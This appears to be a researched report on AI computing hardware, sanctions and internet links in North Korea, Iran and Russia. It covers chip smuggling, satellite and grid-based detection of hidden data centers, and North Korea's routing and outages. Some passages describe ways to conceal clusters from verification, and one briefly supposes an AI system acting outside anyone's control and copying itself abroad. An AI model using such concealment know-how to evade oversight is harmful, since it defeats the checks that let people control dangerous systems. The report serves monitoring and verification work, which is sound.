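# AI computing power and internet links in North Korea, Iran and Russia

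## What hosting an AI system takes, and what sanctions restrict

North Korea, Iran and Russia are under heavy sanctions and export controls. Export controls require a licence to sell listed goods to certain countries or buyers, and the American lists include the chips that run large artificial intelligence (AI) models. All three states still have some computing hardware and some connection to the global internet. How much they have is uncertain, because their governments publish no full inventory and much of the equipment came through middlemen. The amount they have affects whether such a state could host a dangerous AI system, either by training one or by running a copy of one made elsewhere, and how far outsiders could reach the machines.

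Here, a *dangerous AI system* is one that other states want stopped. Its host may be misusing it, for example to break into foreign computer networks, or it may be acting outside anyone's control. Because the definition depends on what other governments want rather than on a test score, people can disagree about whether a given system meets it. The definition covers situations that call for different responses. A government that misuses a system will hide it, guard it and repair it. But if a government has lost control of a system, or never noticed it running in a rented server rack, it may want the system off as much as anyone, and contacting that government could achieve more than an attack.

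### What an AI site needs

The scarce component is the AI accelerator, a chip designed for the arithmetic of AI models. Most accelerators are graphics processors (GPUs), and the best known are Nvidia's A100, from 2020, and H100, from 2022. A standard server holds eight. Large jobs run across many servers that must constantly exchange results, so slow links between the chips make them much less useful for such jobs.

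An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so a thousand H100s need about 1.3 megawatts and a hundred thousand need about 130. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, which fans or chilled water must carry away. One server can sit in a university basement with decent air conditioning, but a 130-megawatt site needs a substation and is hard to conceal. Large clusters also need skilled staff. With thousands of chips, something breaks on most days, and engineers have to find the fault, swap the part and restart the job from its last saved point.

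The outside connection is the easiest requirement to meet. Text uses very little bandwidth, and even a large model can be transferred as a file. A 140-gigabyte model would take about three hours to download over a modest 100-megabit-per-second line, or someone could carry it across a border on a pocket-sized drive.

### Training and inference

That file holds the *model weights*, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. *Training* is the very long computation that produces them. *Inference* is running the finished model to get answers or actions.

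A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at six arithmetic operations for every weight and every token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Inference costs about two operations per weight for each token that the model reads or writes. Take a model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

- Training needs 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. An H100 that sustains 40 percent of its peak speed would need about 500 years. A thousand of them would need six months.
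- Writing a 1,000-token answer needs 2 × 70 billion × 1,000, or 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations, about a third of a second of one H100's arithmetic at the same rate.

A single user actually waits longer for the answer, perhaps twenty seconds, because the chips must read all the model's weights from memory for each new token. The chips must also have enough memory to hold the model. At two bytes per weight, it fills 140 gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80, so the minimum is two chips.

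Training also needs all its chips to be closely connected for months, while copies of a finished model can run in separate buildings with no link between them. A state that cannot train a strong model may therefore be able to run one, if it can download an *open-weight model* (one whose developer has released the weights publicly) or steal the weights of a closed one. It could also adapt the model by *fine-tuning*, a short extra round of training that uses a small fraction of the computing power of the original. However, the low figure for inference covers only one copy answering one question. Running thousands of copies around the clock on long tasks would need a large data center, and the largest models do not fit in a single H100 server.

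### Counting mixed chips

Sanctioned buyers acquire whatever chips they can, so their stocks mix several generations of hardware. Analysts compare such stocks by converting them into *H100-equivalents*, the number of H100s with the same peak arithmetic speed. At 16-bit precision, a common number format for training, an A100 performs about 312 trillion operations a second and an H100 about 989 trillion, so a hundred A100s count as about 32 H100-equivalents.

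The unit is convenient but easy to misuse. Nvidia also advertises an H100 speed about twice as high, which applies only when half the numbers in a calculation are zeros that the chip can skip, so confusing the two figures roughly doubles or halves the result. The unit also leaves out memory and the connections between chips. Nvidia's A800, a version of the A100 for the Chinese market, has the same arithmetic speed as the A100 but slower connections to other chips, yet both count as 0.32 of an H100.

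### How a country joins the internet

The internet is made up of separately run networks. A network with one operator and its own routing number is called an *autonomous system* (AS). Russia has thousands, while North Korea relies on one, AS131279.

These networks learn routes to each other through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). For example, a ministry's network announces its block of addresses to a neighbouring network, which adds its own number to the announcement and passes it on. Each network after that does the same, until a network on another continent has a list of the steps back to the ministry. Data for the ministry then follows that list. Networks of similar standing often exchange their own customers' traffic without charge. To reach the rest of the internet, a network pays a *transit provider*, which carries its traffic and announces its addresses there.

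How easily a country can be cut off from the global internet depends on how many of its networks buy transit abroad, from whom, and over which cables. If its only transit provider stops passing on its route announcements, the country's addresses disappear from the global internet within minutes. The country's own government can do the same by withdrawing the announcements. In either case the machines keep running, and computers inside the country can still exchange data if the domestic network has its own routes and directories. Some connections, such as satellite terminals, are unaffected.

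### Four routes to a machine

*Reachability* is how far outsiders can affect a machine. They can cut its links, withhold parts, intrude on it or attack it physically.

Cutting the internet links isolates a machine but leaves it running. An AI system can then no longer attack foreign networks or copy itself to computers abroad, but a security service can still use a model within the country.

Withholding parts works slowly, because installed chips keep running until they fail, but it can prevent a large training cluster from being built. It also extends to repairs and updates. An Nvidia spokesperson told Gerut (2026), for *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, that the company provides no service or support for diverted systems. Nvidia has an interest in making smuggled servers sound useless, though, and many buyers evidently think they can manage without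 its support.

A cyber operation can halt a data center without anyone crossing a border, but intruders have few ways into a site that is kept off the internet. A physical attack destroys hardware that a sanctioned state will struggle to replace, and there is precedent for one in the 2026 strikes on data centers in Iran and Russia. The attacker must know which building to hit, however, and risks a wider war, possibly with Russia or North Korea, which have nuclear weapons. Copies of the AI system's weights stored elsewhere would survive either kind of attack.

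Sanctions law governs the supply route, and it differs a great deal among the three countries.

### North Korea

The broadest restriction on what North Korea may buy is the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2397 (2017)*, adopted after the country launched a ballistic missile. Paragraph 7 requires every UN member to prevent the direct or indirect supply of "all industrial machinery (HS codes 84 and 85)". In the HS system of international customs categories, chapter 84 includes computers and servers, and chapter 85 includes chips and network equipment.

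The import paragraph does not contain the words "computer" or "chip", and it bans "industrial" machinery. Paragraph 6, on North Korea's exports, lists "machinery" and "electrical equipment" under the same two codes without that word, so a seller might argue that an office server falls outside the import ban. NK News took the wider view in *Resolution 2397 bans N. Korea from buying all machinery, electronics, vehicles*. That is the more natural reading, because the import paragraph cites both chapters whole and exempts only spare parts for listed models of civilian airliner.

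The resolution's trade paragraphs cover goods rather than cloud services or connectivity, so a Chinese or Russian carrier can sell North Korea internet transit without breaching them. American firms face a stricter rule under Executive Order 13722, of March 2016, which bars them from exporting goods, technology, or services such as rented computing to North Korea without authorisation. Resolution 2397 also affects North Korea's access to skills and money, because paragraph 8 gave states 24 months to send home North Koreans earning income on their territory.

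The UN no longer has independent experts checking compliance. A Panel of Experts reported twice a year until its mandate ran out on 30 April 2024, after Russia vetoed its renewal. The sanctions committee that the panel served still exists. It had no chair in summer 2026 because Council members could not agree on how to share out such posts, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), a briefing from an organisation that follows the Council's work.

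Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up a substitute, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, in October 2024. Its earlier reports covered North Korea's military cooperation with Russia and its cyber and information technology activity. Its most recent, *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), covers workers abroad. The team uses its members' government information and open sources, and acknowledges that it cannot independently verify everything in the media reports it uses. China and Russia are not members, although North Korea's trade and internet links run through them. According to Security Council Report, some Council members appear to think the team lacks the authority of a body with a UN mandate. In October 2026, eleven countries and the European Union again called for the sanctions to be enforced. Pyongyang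 dismissed their statement as a "strategic failure", according to Yonhap's *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

### Iran

Governments disagree on whether UN sanctions on Iran are in force. The 2015 nuclear agreement lifted them but included a "snapback" procedure to restore them if Iran broke its commitments. France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered snapback in August 2025, and the United Nations reports that the Security Council then twice failed to adopt a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. According to a UN transcript, the United Kingdom holds that the process finished on 28 September 2025 and put six resolutions back in force. Russia holds that the resolution endorsing the agreement expired on 18 October 2025 and that the Council has no further role in the matter, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Russia, China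 veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*.

Monitoring of the UN sanctions on Iran never restarted. Snapback formally revived a panel of experts, but the Security Council could not reach the consensus needed to appoint its members. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, while eleven members voted in favour and Pakistan and Somalia abstained, according to Nichols (2026) in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*. The panel's parent committee has no fixed term, as The Citizen noted in *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*, but Russia and China reject its revival too. After the vote, Britain told the General Assembly that the sanctions still bind every member state, in a statement published by Newsroom America.

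This dispute matters less for AI hardware than it may seem, because the six resolutions target nuclear and missile goods and conventional arms. Unlike Resolution 2397, they do not ban machinery or electronics as a class. American law is more restrictive. The Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations forbid Americans to export goods, technology or services to Iran without authorisation, including accelerators, servers and rented computing. Foreign companies also need a licence to re-export controlled American products to Iran, and the United States can penalise them for dealing with Iranians on its sanctions list. The European Union restored its own nuclear-related sanctions on 29 September 2025.

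Connectivity is the main exception. General License D-2, which the US Treasury issued in September 2022, allowed American companies to supply Iranians with communication tools, the cloud services behind them and consumer-grade internet access. It was meant to help ordinary people get around censorship and did not give companies general permission to rent AI servers to the state. In August 2026, the Treasury's sanctions office suspended five other licences (OFAC, *Suspension of Certain Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations General Licenses*, 2026). None concerned communications, but two concerned education and academic exchange, so the suspension bears on how Iranian engineers are trained.

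The United States briefly eased sanctions on Iran in 2026. On 17 June President Trump signed an agreement that waived sanctions and let Iran sell its oil freely, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Operation Economic Outcast Targets Corrupt Regime Insiders Exploiting Iran’s Oil Sector* describes a later American military blockade, with no Iranian oil at sea beyond it. The same campaign added more names to the sanctions list on 23 November, according to OFAC's *Iran-related Designations* (2026).

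### Russia

Russia is under no UN sanctions because it can veto them. The controls come from the United States, the European Union and their partners. Immediately after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted Russia's and Belarus's access to both advanced and everyday chips. Separate rules on advanced computing chips and computers containing them followed in October 2022, but their stated purpose was to cut off China's access. A lawyer told Gerut that most chip sales to Russia are now either illegal or need a licence that officials often refuse. The controls also cover many foreign-made products that depend on American technology, including Nvidia chips made in Taiwan.

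The rules on services have more gaps. Since September 2024 the United States has barred its firms from providing Russian customers with IT consulting or with cloud services for business-management and design software, but this ban does not cover all rented computing. The European Union went further in October 2025 and prohibited AI and high-performance computing services. Internet traffic remains largely legal. An American licence from April 2022, General License 25, permits telecommunications and internet communication with Russia.

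There is ample evidence that goods get past the controls, but most of it concerns ordinary components. Gerut reports that Ukraine's anti-corruption agency counted 2,797 foreign parts in Russian weapons and traced 72 percent of them to the United States. A typical route runs through a third country such as Turkey or the United Arab Emirates. A microcontroller for a missile is cheap, tiny and widely sold, whereas an eight-chip AI server weighs more than a hundred kilograms, costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and comes from sellers who are supposed to check who will use it.

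Those checks fail too. In one Florida case that Gerut describes, prosecutors said a sham property company got 400 A100s to China through Thailand and Malaysia in about four months. Those chips have roughly the computing power of 130 H100s, which is enough to run many copies of a mid-sized model but far too little to train a leading one. However, the buyers in the large accelerator cases were Chinese, and the cases do not show that Russia obtained similar quantities in the same way.

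## How outsiders measure computing and networks in closed states

Outsiders estimate these countries' computing power and network links from evidence that their governments don't control. This includes route announcements that reach foreign networks, satellite images of rooftop cooling plants, and shipping paperwork held in the countries that sold the equipment. Each kind of evidence can answer only narrow questions. For instance, researchers can use routing records to identify which foreign company connects North Korea to the internet, but not to determine whether any AI accelerators use that connection.

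### Networks

Networks around the world send copies of the BGP routes they receive to free public archives, which store them with the time. An analyst can look up the addresses that a country's networks announce and trace the chain of networks that passed each announcement on to find the first foreign one. A gap in the records for those addresses shows when they disappeared.

Aben's *The Internet in North Korea* used records of internet addresses and network connections to study the country's links in August 2015. The records showed that all 1,024 of North Korea's registered addresses belonged to one organisation, and that China Unicom was the only foreign network directly connected to it. They did not show how many cables ran between the two or how much data those cables could carry. Such records can also miss addresses that a country uses but that are registered to another country. Around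 20 August, two blocks of addresses registered to China dropped out at nearly the same time as the North Korean blocks, and one of the two was linked by name to North Korea's state telecommunications company. But the Chinese blocks had behaved differently from the North Korean ones during an outage ten days earlier, so the timing is only weak evidence that North Korea used them.

Active probing tests whether a machine answers. Aben used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide set of small measuring devices, to query the two servers that hold the directory of North Korean domain names. During one outage, when the country's routes had vanished from the public archives, 20 to 35 percent of the queries still got an answer. Either some networks kept a private route into the country, or somebody was running fake copies of the servers. Path measurements from another outage that month showed that several networks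 could still reach the country. A country that looks disconnected in BGP may therefore still be partly connected.

A scan goes further and checks which services each address offers. The website *Your Friendly North Korean Network Observer* has results from scans of the same 1,024 addresses between December 2011 and late 2014. The scans found web servers running Red Star, North Korea's own version of the Linux operating system, and a MacBook Air whose model name was visible and which may have belonged to a visiting journalist. But most North Korean computers sit behind the equipment at the network's edge and never respond to a scan, so scans can't detect accelerators that accept no connections from abroad.

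Domestic cables do not appear in any of these measurements, so analysts reconstruct them from scattered public records. *Beyond Pyongyang* (2026), by 38 North, a group that studies North Korea, does this for the country's fiber backbone. It starts with a state news agency notice, dated 21 September 1995, on the completion of an optical cable telephone project whose installation the United Nations Development Programme had supported. To trace how far telecommunications reach today, 38 North added state television footage, escapees' accounts and satellite images, which show a mobile base station near the city of Haeju and a television relay in a remote northern county. The backbone now appears to connect most government offices and educational institutions in towns and cities, but its reach in the countryside is unclear.

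Some parts of that reconstruction are better supported than others. A tower in a satellite image is good evidence of a signal in that place but poor evidence of a cable, because a radio link can also feed a tower. The International Telecommunication Union's estimate of 1.18 million fixed telephone lines has not changed since the mid-2000s, probably because nobody has updated it. The records do not give the backbone's capacity, so outsiders cannot tell from them whether clusters in two North Korean cities could work on the same job.

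### Buildings, cooling and power

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, has published its method for estimating the power of data centers using satellite images. Its analysts start with a rough location from news, company statements or permits, then search images of the area for a large building with fan-topped cooling units, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation. They count and measure the fans, and estimate the cooling capacity using the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. They then use the cooling capacity to estimate the power of the computing equipment. Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

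The last step, from power to chips, is much less reliable. When Epoch AI does not know which chips a building holds, it infers them from the owner's known purchases around that time. A buyer of smuggled hardware has no such purchase history. If a building's cooling units indicate 10 megawatts of computing equipment, then with Epoch AI's allowance for switches and other extras, it could hold about 10,800 A100s, equivalent to 3,400 H100s. It could also hold 6,900 H100s, or enough of Nvidia's newer B200s to equal 11,000 H100s. If it holds a cryptocurrency mine or a bank's ordinary servers, the correct number of H100-equivalents is close to zero.

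Thermal images help show whether the equipment is running. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reproduces a satellite image of the heat from a cryptocurrency mine in Rockdale, Texas. The heat alone would not distinguish the mine from an AI cluster.

Satellite images are most useful for checking announcements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with its builder's press releases. On 21 April 2025 the company reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion around August. The company first promised to open the center in the third quarter of 2025, then moved the end of the initial phase to December 2026. A sanctioned government's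 plans for a national AI center deserve at least as much suspicion, since even a commercial firm with customers to satisfy overstated its progress.

Checking a data center with optical images requires knowing its location. The Federation of American Scientists finds such images poorly suited to discovering data centers or monitoring them after construction ends. Its guide to recognising data centers is also limited to sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, far larger than a site that a few crates of smuggled equipment could fill.

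### Trade records, papers and people

Customs data can reveal hardware before anyone installs it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) includes it among the ways to track the parts of a large AI site. An analyst picks the relevant HS codes, compares what other countries report selling to the target before and after sanctions, and looks for third countries whose trade in the same goods jumped. The categories are coarse, with AI servers sharing heading 8471 with laptops and office machines, so an analyst can often learn more from an item's price and weight than from its code. Smugglers can also falsify the description, or ship to a buyer in a third country and keep the final leg out of the records.

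Tender notices are more specific, because a public university that wants a server may have to publish the model, the quantity and the highest price it will pay. The notice proves that the university wanted the machine and had a budget. Only a signed contract or an acceptance certificate shows that it arrived, and a buyer under sanctions has good reason to keep those private.

Scientific papers sometimes reveal which hardware researchers can use. Researchers who train a model commonly state which chips they used so that others can repeat the work. If a paper from a sanctioned country lists four A100s, the researchers had access to at least four, since papers usually leave out machines that the experiment did not use. The paper does not show where the chips were, because the researchers may have rented them through a foreign cloud company or borrowed them from a co-author abroad.

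Court files are often the most detailed source on smuggling, because prosecutors must set out what moved, when and through whom. The route of the 400 A100s in the Florida case became public this way. But an indictment is only the prosecution's account until a guilty plea or verdict supports it. The number of cases also depends on how hard investigators look, so a country with no cases may still have undetected smuggling.

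Testimony can cover what the other methods miss, such as what a locked room contains and who uses it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) lists spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and formal interviews as possible sources. However, a defector's knowledge may be years old, and a trader has an incentive to exaggerate their stock. Useful accounts give a model number, date or address that others can check.

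### Rankings and the Epoch AI dataset

The TOP500, the best-known public list of powerful computers, ranks systems by how fast they solve a large set of linear equations. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* why it is a poor guide to AI hardware. Owners enter voluntarily, and Chinese owners stopped submitting systems in 2022, presumably to avoid scrutiny and American sanctions. Owners of smuggled chips have the same reason not to enter. The test also uses 64-bit numbers, while AI work uses 16 bits or fewer. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku score similarly on the test, but Eagle is almost seven times as fast at 8-bit precision because Fugaku has no GPUs.

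Pilz and colleagues built their own dataset, which Epoch AI maintains and now calls *Data on GPU clusters* (2025). It includes a system if it is on one campus, contains chips suited to AI, and had at least 1 percent of the performance of the world's leading AI system when it started up. This threshold rises as the leading system becomes more powerful. In early 2019 the leader was Summit, an American government machine with 27,648 of Nvidia's older V100 chips, so about 280 V100s were enough to qualify. By March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, and a new system needed about 2,000 H100s. A cluster of 1,000 H100s that started up that month could train the 70-billion-weight model in the earlier calculation within six months, but the dataset would exclude it even if its owner described it openly.

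To find candidates, the researchers ran automated Google searches for terms such as "GPU cluster" over successive 12-day periods, along with searches by country and year. A language model extracted system names and chip counts from more than 20,000 websites, which produced about 2,500 candidates for people to check. The researchers also added systems from the TOP500 list and calculated their chip counts by dividing each machine's listed accelerator cores by the number of cores per chip. The final dataset had 825 entries. The researchers used 470 for their analysis and set aside the rest, mostly planned systems, probable duplicates and those below the threshold.

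Pilz and colleagues estimate that the dataset covers 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity as of March 2025. Coverage is uneven. The dataset includes 20 to 37 percent of the H100s and H200s made by then, but under 1.5 percent of the A800s and H800s that Nvidia made for China, a likely source of chips for neighbours under sanctions. The researchers acknowledge that their searches can miss systems described in languages other than English or Chinese, which include Russian, Persian and Korean. For Chinese systems, Epoch AI hides the names and rounds the numbers because it fears that owners would otherwise remove the public pages it relies on.

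The United States accounts for about 75 percent of the computing performance in the 2025 analysis and China for 15 percent, leaving roughly 10 percent for all other countries combined, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. The true shares of those three could be higher or lower, since each has reasons to hide some hardware and to advertise some. The dataset is missing at least four-fifths of the world's capacity, so a country's absence from it is weak evidence that the country has no large cluster, and no evidence about clusters below the threshold.

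Epoch AI's separate, satellite-based database of data centers has better coverage. It covered an estimated 46 percent of global AI computing on 3 December 2026, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 79 percent. Most of its entries are in the United States, and Epoch AI warns that many sites under 100 megawatts may be missing.

### Finding a data center that someone wants to hide

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) ask in *How to Catch a GPU* how small an AI site can be before outsiders can no longer spot it. Their answer depends on cooling equipment and initially assumes that nobody has tried to disguise the building.

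| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Appearance from above | Chance of detection by satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building this small | Good |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those at a hospital or supermarket | Poor |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | Close to none |

The 10-megawatt threshold is based on thin evidence, a single test of an image classifier that found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed the four below it, the largest of which drew 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a more determined search could find smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may already do better.

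Deliberate concealment raises the detection threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) compares ways to hide a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents. A data center on the seabed would be hard to spot once in place, but building it would require a conspicuous marine operation. A mine or excavated cavity is easier to maintain. An ordinary industrial building is the easiest to set up, and deliveries and commuting staff attract no attention there.

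Electricity data can reveal far smaller sites, if outsiders can get it. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, studies clusters of 16 H100s, which draw about 26 kilowatts with cooling, the same as 20 American homes. A utility can compare the power that leaves a substation with the total on its customers' meters and investigate any gap. It can also flag customers whose demand barely drops at night. The Canadian utility BC Hydro used the first method against cannabis growers who were stealing power. Parshall estimates that about 4,000 of these sites existed at the peak, typically drawing 20 to 40 kilowatts each, and the utility cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

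This kind of search would miss a cluster behind the meter of a large factory, and Parshall counts about 235,000 American sites that could hide 16 chips that way. For a training run of 10²⁶ operations, about sixteen times the 70-billion-weight example, an operator would have to spread the work over some 130 such clusters for two years. Fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would then have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them.

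These methods require unfalsified grid data and the right to enter buildings. The Iranian and Russian governments have both at home. A foreign government has no right to enter the buildings and can get the data only by stealing it. A small cluster may therefore be detectable by its host government but not by anyone else.

### A scale of evidence

The grades below apply to single claims rather than whole sources, because one satellite image can firmly establish that a building exists but leave its contents to guesswork. A calculated figure gets the grade of its weakest input, so a chip count based on rooftop fans and an assumed chip model is conjecture, even if the fans were carefully measured. Finding nothing counts as evidence of absence only if the method would probably have found something. Years of satellite images without an undisguised 100-megawatt AI site in North Korea would be good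 evidence that none exists, but a lack of reports of a 100-chip cluster would be almost no evidence against one.

| Grade | What the claim rests on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | A measurement or image that other outsiders can check for themselves | China Unicom as North Korea's only foreign neighbour in the BGP records of August 2015 |
| Documented | A record whose author would pay a price for falsifying it, or two sources that did not draw on each other | A guilty plea that specifies the chips and the route |
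| Reported | One identifiable source with direct knowledge and no independent check | A trader's account of a delivery, an indictment, or an owner's description of a working cluster |
| Announced | A plan or promise from someone who gains if others believe it | The first opening date for the Ajman data center |
| Conjectured | An analyst's inference about what is possible or typical | The number of accelerators in a building whose power is known and whose chips are not |

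## North Korea's internet links through China and Russia

In the routing records of August 2015, North Korea connected directly to only one foreign network, the state-owned carrier China Unicom. It has since gained a second route, through Russia, but its official presence on the internet is no larger. Star Joint Venture, which the state telecommunications company founded with a Thai partner, Loxley Pacific, runs all of it as a single network, AS131279. In April 2026 CAIDA, a research center that maps how networks connect, listed Star with four address blocks containing 1,024 addresses in total, and two transit providers, the networks that link it to the rest of the internet. Star had no customers with routing numbers of their own, and no network exchanged traffic with it as an equal.

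Many computers can share one address, so the country's 1,024 addresses do not limit it to 1,024 connected computers, and they can't be used to estimate how much hardware is behind Star's equipment.

### How the two routes divide the addresses

Star first appeared in the global routing tables in late 2010. The network analyst Doug Madory told CircleID in *Russia Appears to Have Begun Providing an Internet Connection to North Korea* (2017) that Star relied on China Unicom for almost seven years, apart from some use of the satellite operator Intelsat between 2012 and 2013. On 1 October 2017, just before 09:08 UTC, a second route appeared through the Russian carrier TransTelekom (AS20485). TransTelekom could reach 256 North Korean addresses at first, according to The Register's *Russian telco backs up North Korea's sole Internet link* (2017).

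TransTelekom belongs to Russia's railway operator and runs its fiber alongside the tracks. A map on the company's website showed a line from Vladivostok to the North Korean border. In *Russia Provides New Internet Connection to North Korea* (2017), 38 North inferred from the map that the cable crosses the Friendship Bridge, a railway bridge over the Tumen River that was then the only crossing between the two countries. That is a sensible guess, but the routing data cannot confirm it. TransTelekom said only that it "historically" had a connection to North Korea's network under an agreement signed in 2009. If so, a cable may have been in place for years before it showed up in any public routing record, because BGP records show when two networks start exchanging routes, not when the cable between them was laid.

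No outsider has documented why the route opened when it did. According to The Register, Madory and Martyn Williams, a specialist in North Korean technology who spotted the route with him, suspected that Pyongyang was uneasy about China's leverage. Washington was pressing China to end all business with North Korea at the time, and a reported American denial-of-service campaign against North Korean hackers was due to end the day before the route opened. *Russia Is North Korea's New Internet Provider* (Detrick, 2017) reports one expert's speculation that Russia's motive might be to win favour in Pyongyang.

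Star splits its 1,024 addresses into four blocks of 256 and announces each block separately, so it can choose a different provider for each. Madory (2025), in *North Korea Downed by Faulty ROA*, traced two of the blocks in March 2025. The outside world reached the block beginning 175.45.176 only through China and the one beginning 175.45.177 only through Russia, so neither link was serving as a backup for those two blocks.

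By then, the Chinese route also had an extra step, Cenbong Holdings, which received Star's announcement and passed it to China Unicom, which passed it to the rest of the world. The address-data company IPinfo places Cenbong's responding machines in Hong Kong and lists Star as the only network that depends on Cenbong. Cenbong has a second provider, HKBN, also in Hong Kong, but the routes Madory traced did not use it.

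These records do not measure traffic. A route announcement does not show how much data outsiders send to a block of addresses, and replies can leave by the other link because Star chooses the outgoing path itself. One block of 256 addresses might carry nearly all the country's traffic and another almost none. The number and capacity of the cables are still unknown, as they were in 2015.

Recorded Future, an American threat-intelligence company, found that the volume of activity to and from North Korean networks grew by nearly 300 percent in almost three years from early 2017. It counted added capacity from the Russian link among the likely reasons. The figure is relative, and the starting volume may have been very small. Absolute capacity hardly matters for obtaining an AI model, because even a modest connection can download one within hours. It would matter more if North Korea wanted to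 serve many users abroad or move huge sets of training data.

### Borrowed addresses and satellites

Some North Korean traffic uses addresses that belong to other countries' networks. Besides Star's own range, Recorded Future has tracked a block of 256 addresses that a Chinese carrier assigned to North Korea and another from a Russian satellite company.

The evidence for the satellite addresses is weaker than for the Chinese ones. Aben noted in 2015 that other researchers had found satellite providers' address records naming North Korean customers, but he thought the entries looked out of date. Such entries can remain in a registry for years after a contract ends. The evidence for the Intelsat service is stronger because Star's own routes ran over it, but the service lasted only about a year. It is unknown whether any satellite link is in use in 2026. Even a low-capacity link would be valuable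 to Pyongyang because it would not need a cable through China or Russia.

### The domestic network

Most North Koreans have never used the internet. In August 2026, 38 North described heavily monitored access at some universities and organisations in Pyongyang. In 2017 it also listed government departments, major companies, foreigners with smartphones and the military's cyber units as having access, and it suspected that elite families did too.

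Ordinary people can use only a separate national intranet, often called Kwangmyong. They reach it from PCs over the national data network, which runs on the fiber backbone, and from smartphones over the mobile network. The country has about 6 to 7 million mobile lines, and the International Telecommunication Union estimates that 94 percent of the population lives within range of a signal. Phones cannot call abroad. The intranet carries domestic websites, electronic payments, shopping apps and a distance-learning system with courses from major universities. Most services require users to sign on with a national ID. Study centers at companies and schools often have to pay for their own connection and equipment, so those in areas with network coverage may still lack a working terminal.

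If the North Korean government ran an AI model on a server in Pyongyang, ministries, laboratories and universities across the country could use it even while the internet links through China and Russia were both down.

North Korea's intranet is separate from the internet, but files can move between them. An engineer could download an open-weight model on an internet terminal and use a portable drive to copy it to a machine on the intranet.

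### The outage of 7 June 2025

North Korea lost its internet connections on the morning of Saturday 7 June 2025. The websites of the foreign ministry, the state news services and the airline Air Koryo went offline, and email failed. Junade Ali, a British-based researcher who monitors the country's networks, told Reuters that the fault affected all routes, "whether they come in via China or Russia" (*North Korea's internet hit by a major outage*, RNZ, 2025). Sites began to return around midday. NK News (2025) reported that the outage lasted nine hours.

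The failure extended beyond a few web servers. Asianet Newsable reported that Nicholas Roy, who writes a blog on the North Korean internet, observed that the routes had disappeared from BGP, so foreign networks no longer had any path to the addresses.

Ali and Williams both thought the cause was internal, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Hit by Major Internet Outage, Likely Due to Internal Cause*. China Unicom and TransTelekom are separate companies in separate countries, and their lines enter North Korea across different borders. It is much more likely that Star, which they share, failed than that both lines failed independently on the same night.

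The cause could be a router through which both links pass, the power supply to a building, or a bad configuration that Star loaded onto all its equipment. The government could also have ordered the shutdown. Ali said he could not tell whether the outage was deliberate, and a deliberate shutdown looks much like a failure from outside.

The simultaneous failure of both links does not rule out an attack. Neighbouring networks exchange short, regular messages to confirm that their BGP connection is alive, and drop each other's routes when the messages stop. A flood of junk traffic aimed at Star's routers could crowd out those messages on both links. The failure therefore points to a shared weak spot inside North Korea, but does not establish who or what triggered it.

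Before 2017, the Chinese link was the obvious weak spot. In *North Korea gets a new Internet link from Russia*, on his site North Korea Tech, Williams called it a single point of failure. The Russian route removed that weakness, at least in principle, but left another behind the link, at a device or building that no public evidence identifies. IPinfo lists the network AS131279 under the name Ryugyong-dong, a neighbourhood of Pyongyang, but a registered name doesn't prove that the routers are there.

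An error in address records can also disrupt traffic over both links at once. On 18 March 2025 the Asia-Pacific address registry, APNIC, signed North Korea's first Route Origin Authorization, a record that certifies which network may announce a range of addresses and how finely it may divide the range. The record covered Star's range only as a single block of 1,024 addresses, but Star was announcing four blocks of 256. Within minutes, carriers that check these records began to reject all four. According to Madory, the Swedish carrier Arelion was the first to drop the Chinese-routed block, GTT and Verizon soon followed, and some other large carriers never stopped passing it on. Although both foreign links were working throughout, the country was hard to reach from much of the world for more than 16 hours, until it published corrected records. Madory notes that such a mismatch is the most common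 mistake of its kind.

### The outages of 2026

Public monitors recorded at least two more disruptions in the second half of 2026. The first came on 11 August, when the outage monitor IODA, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, issued two critical alerts for Pyongyang, 90 minutes apart, after the city's BGP signal collapsed. Voidly's *Internet connectivity disruption in North Korea* (2026) records the alerts but gives no cause, and no other source supports them.

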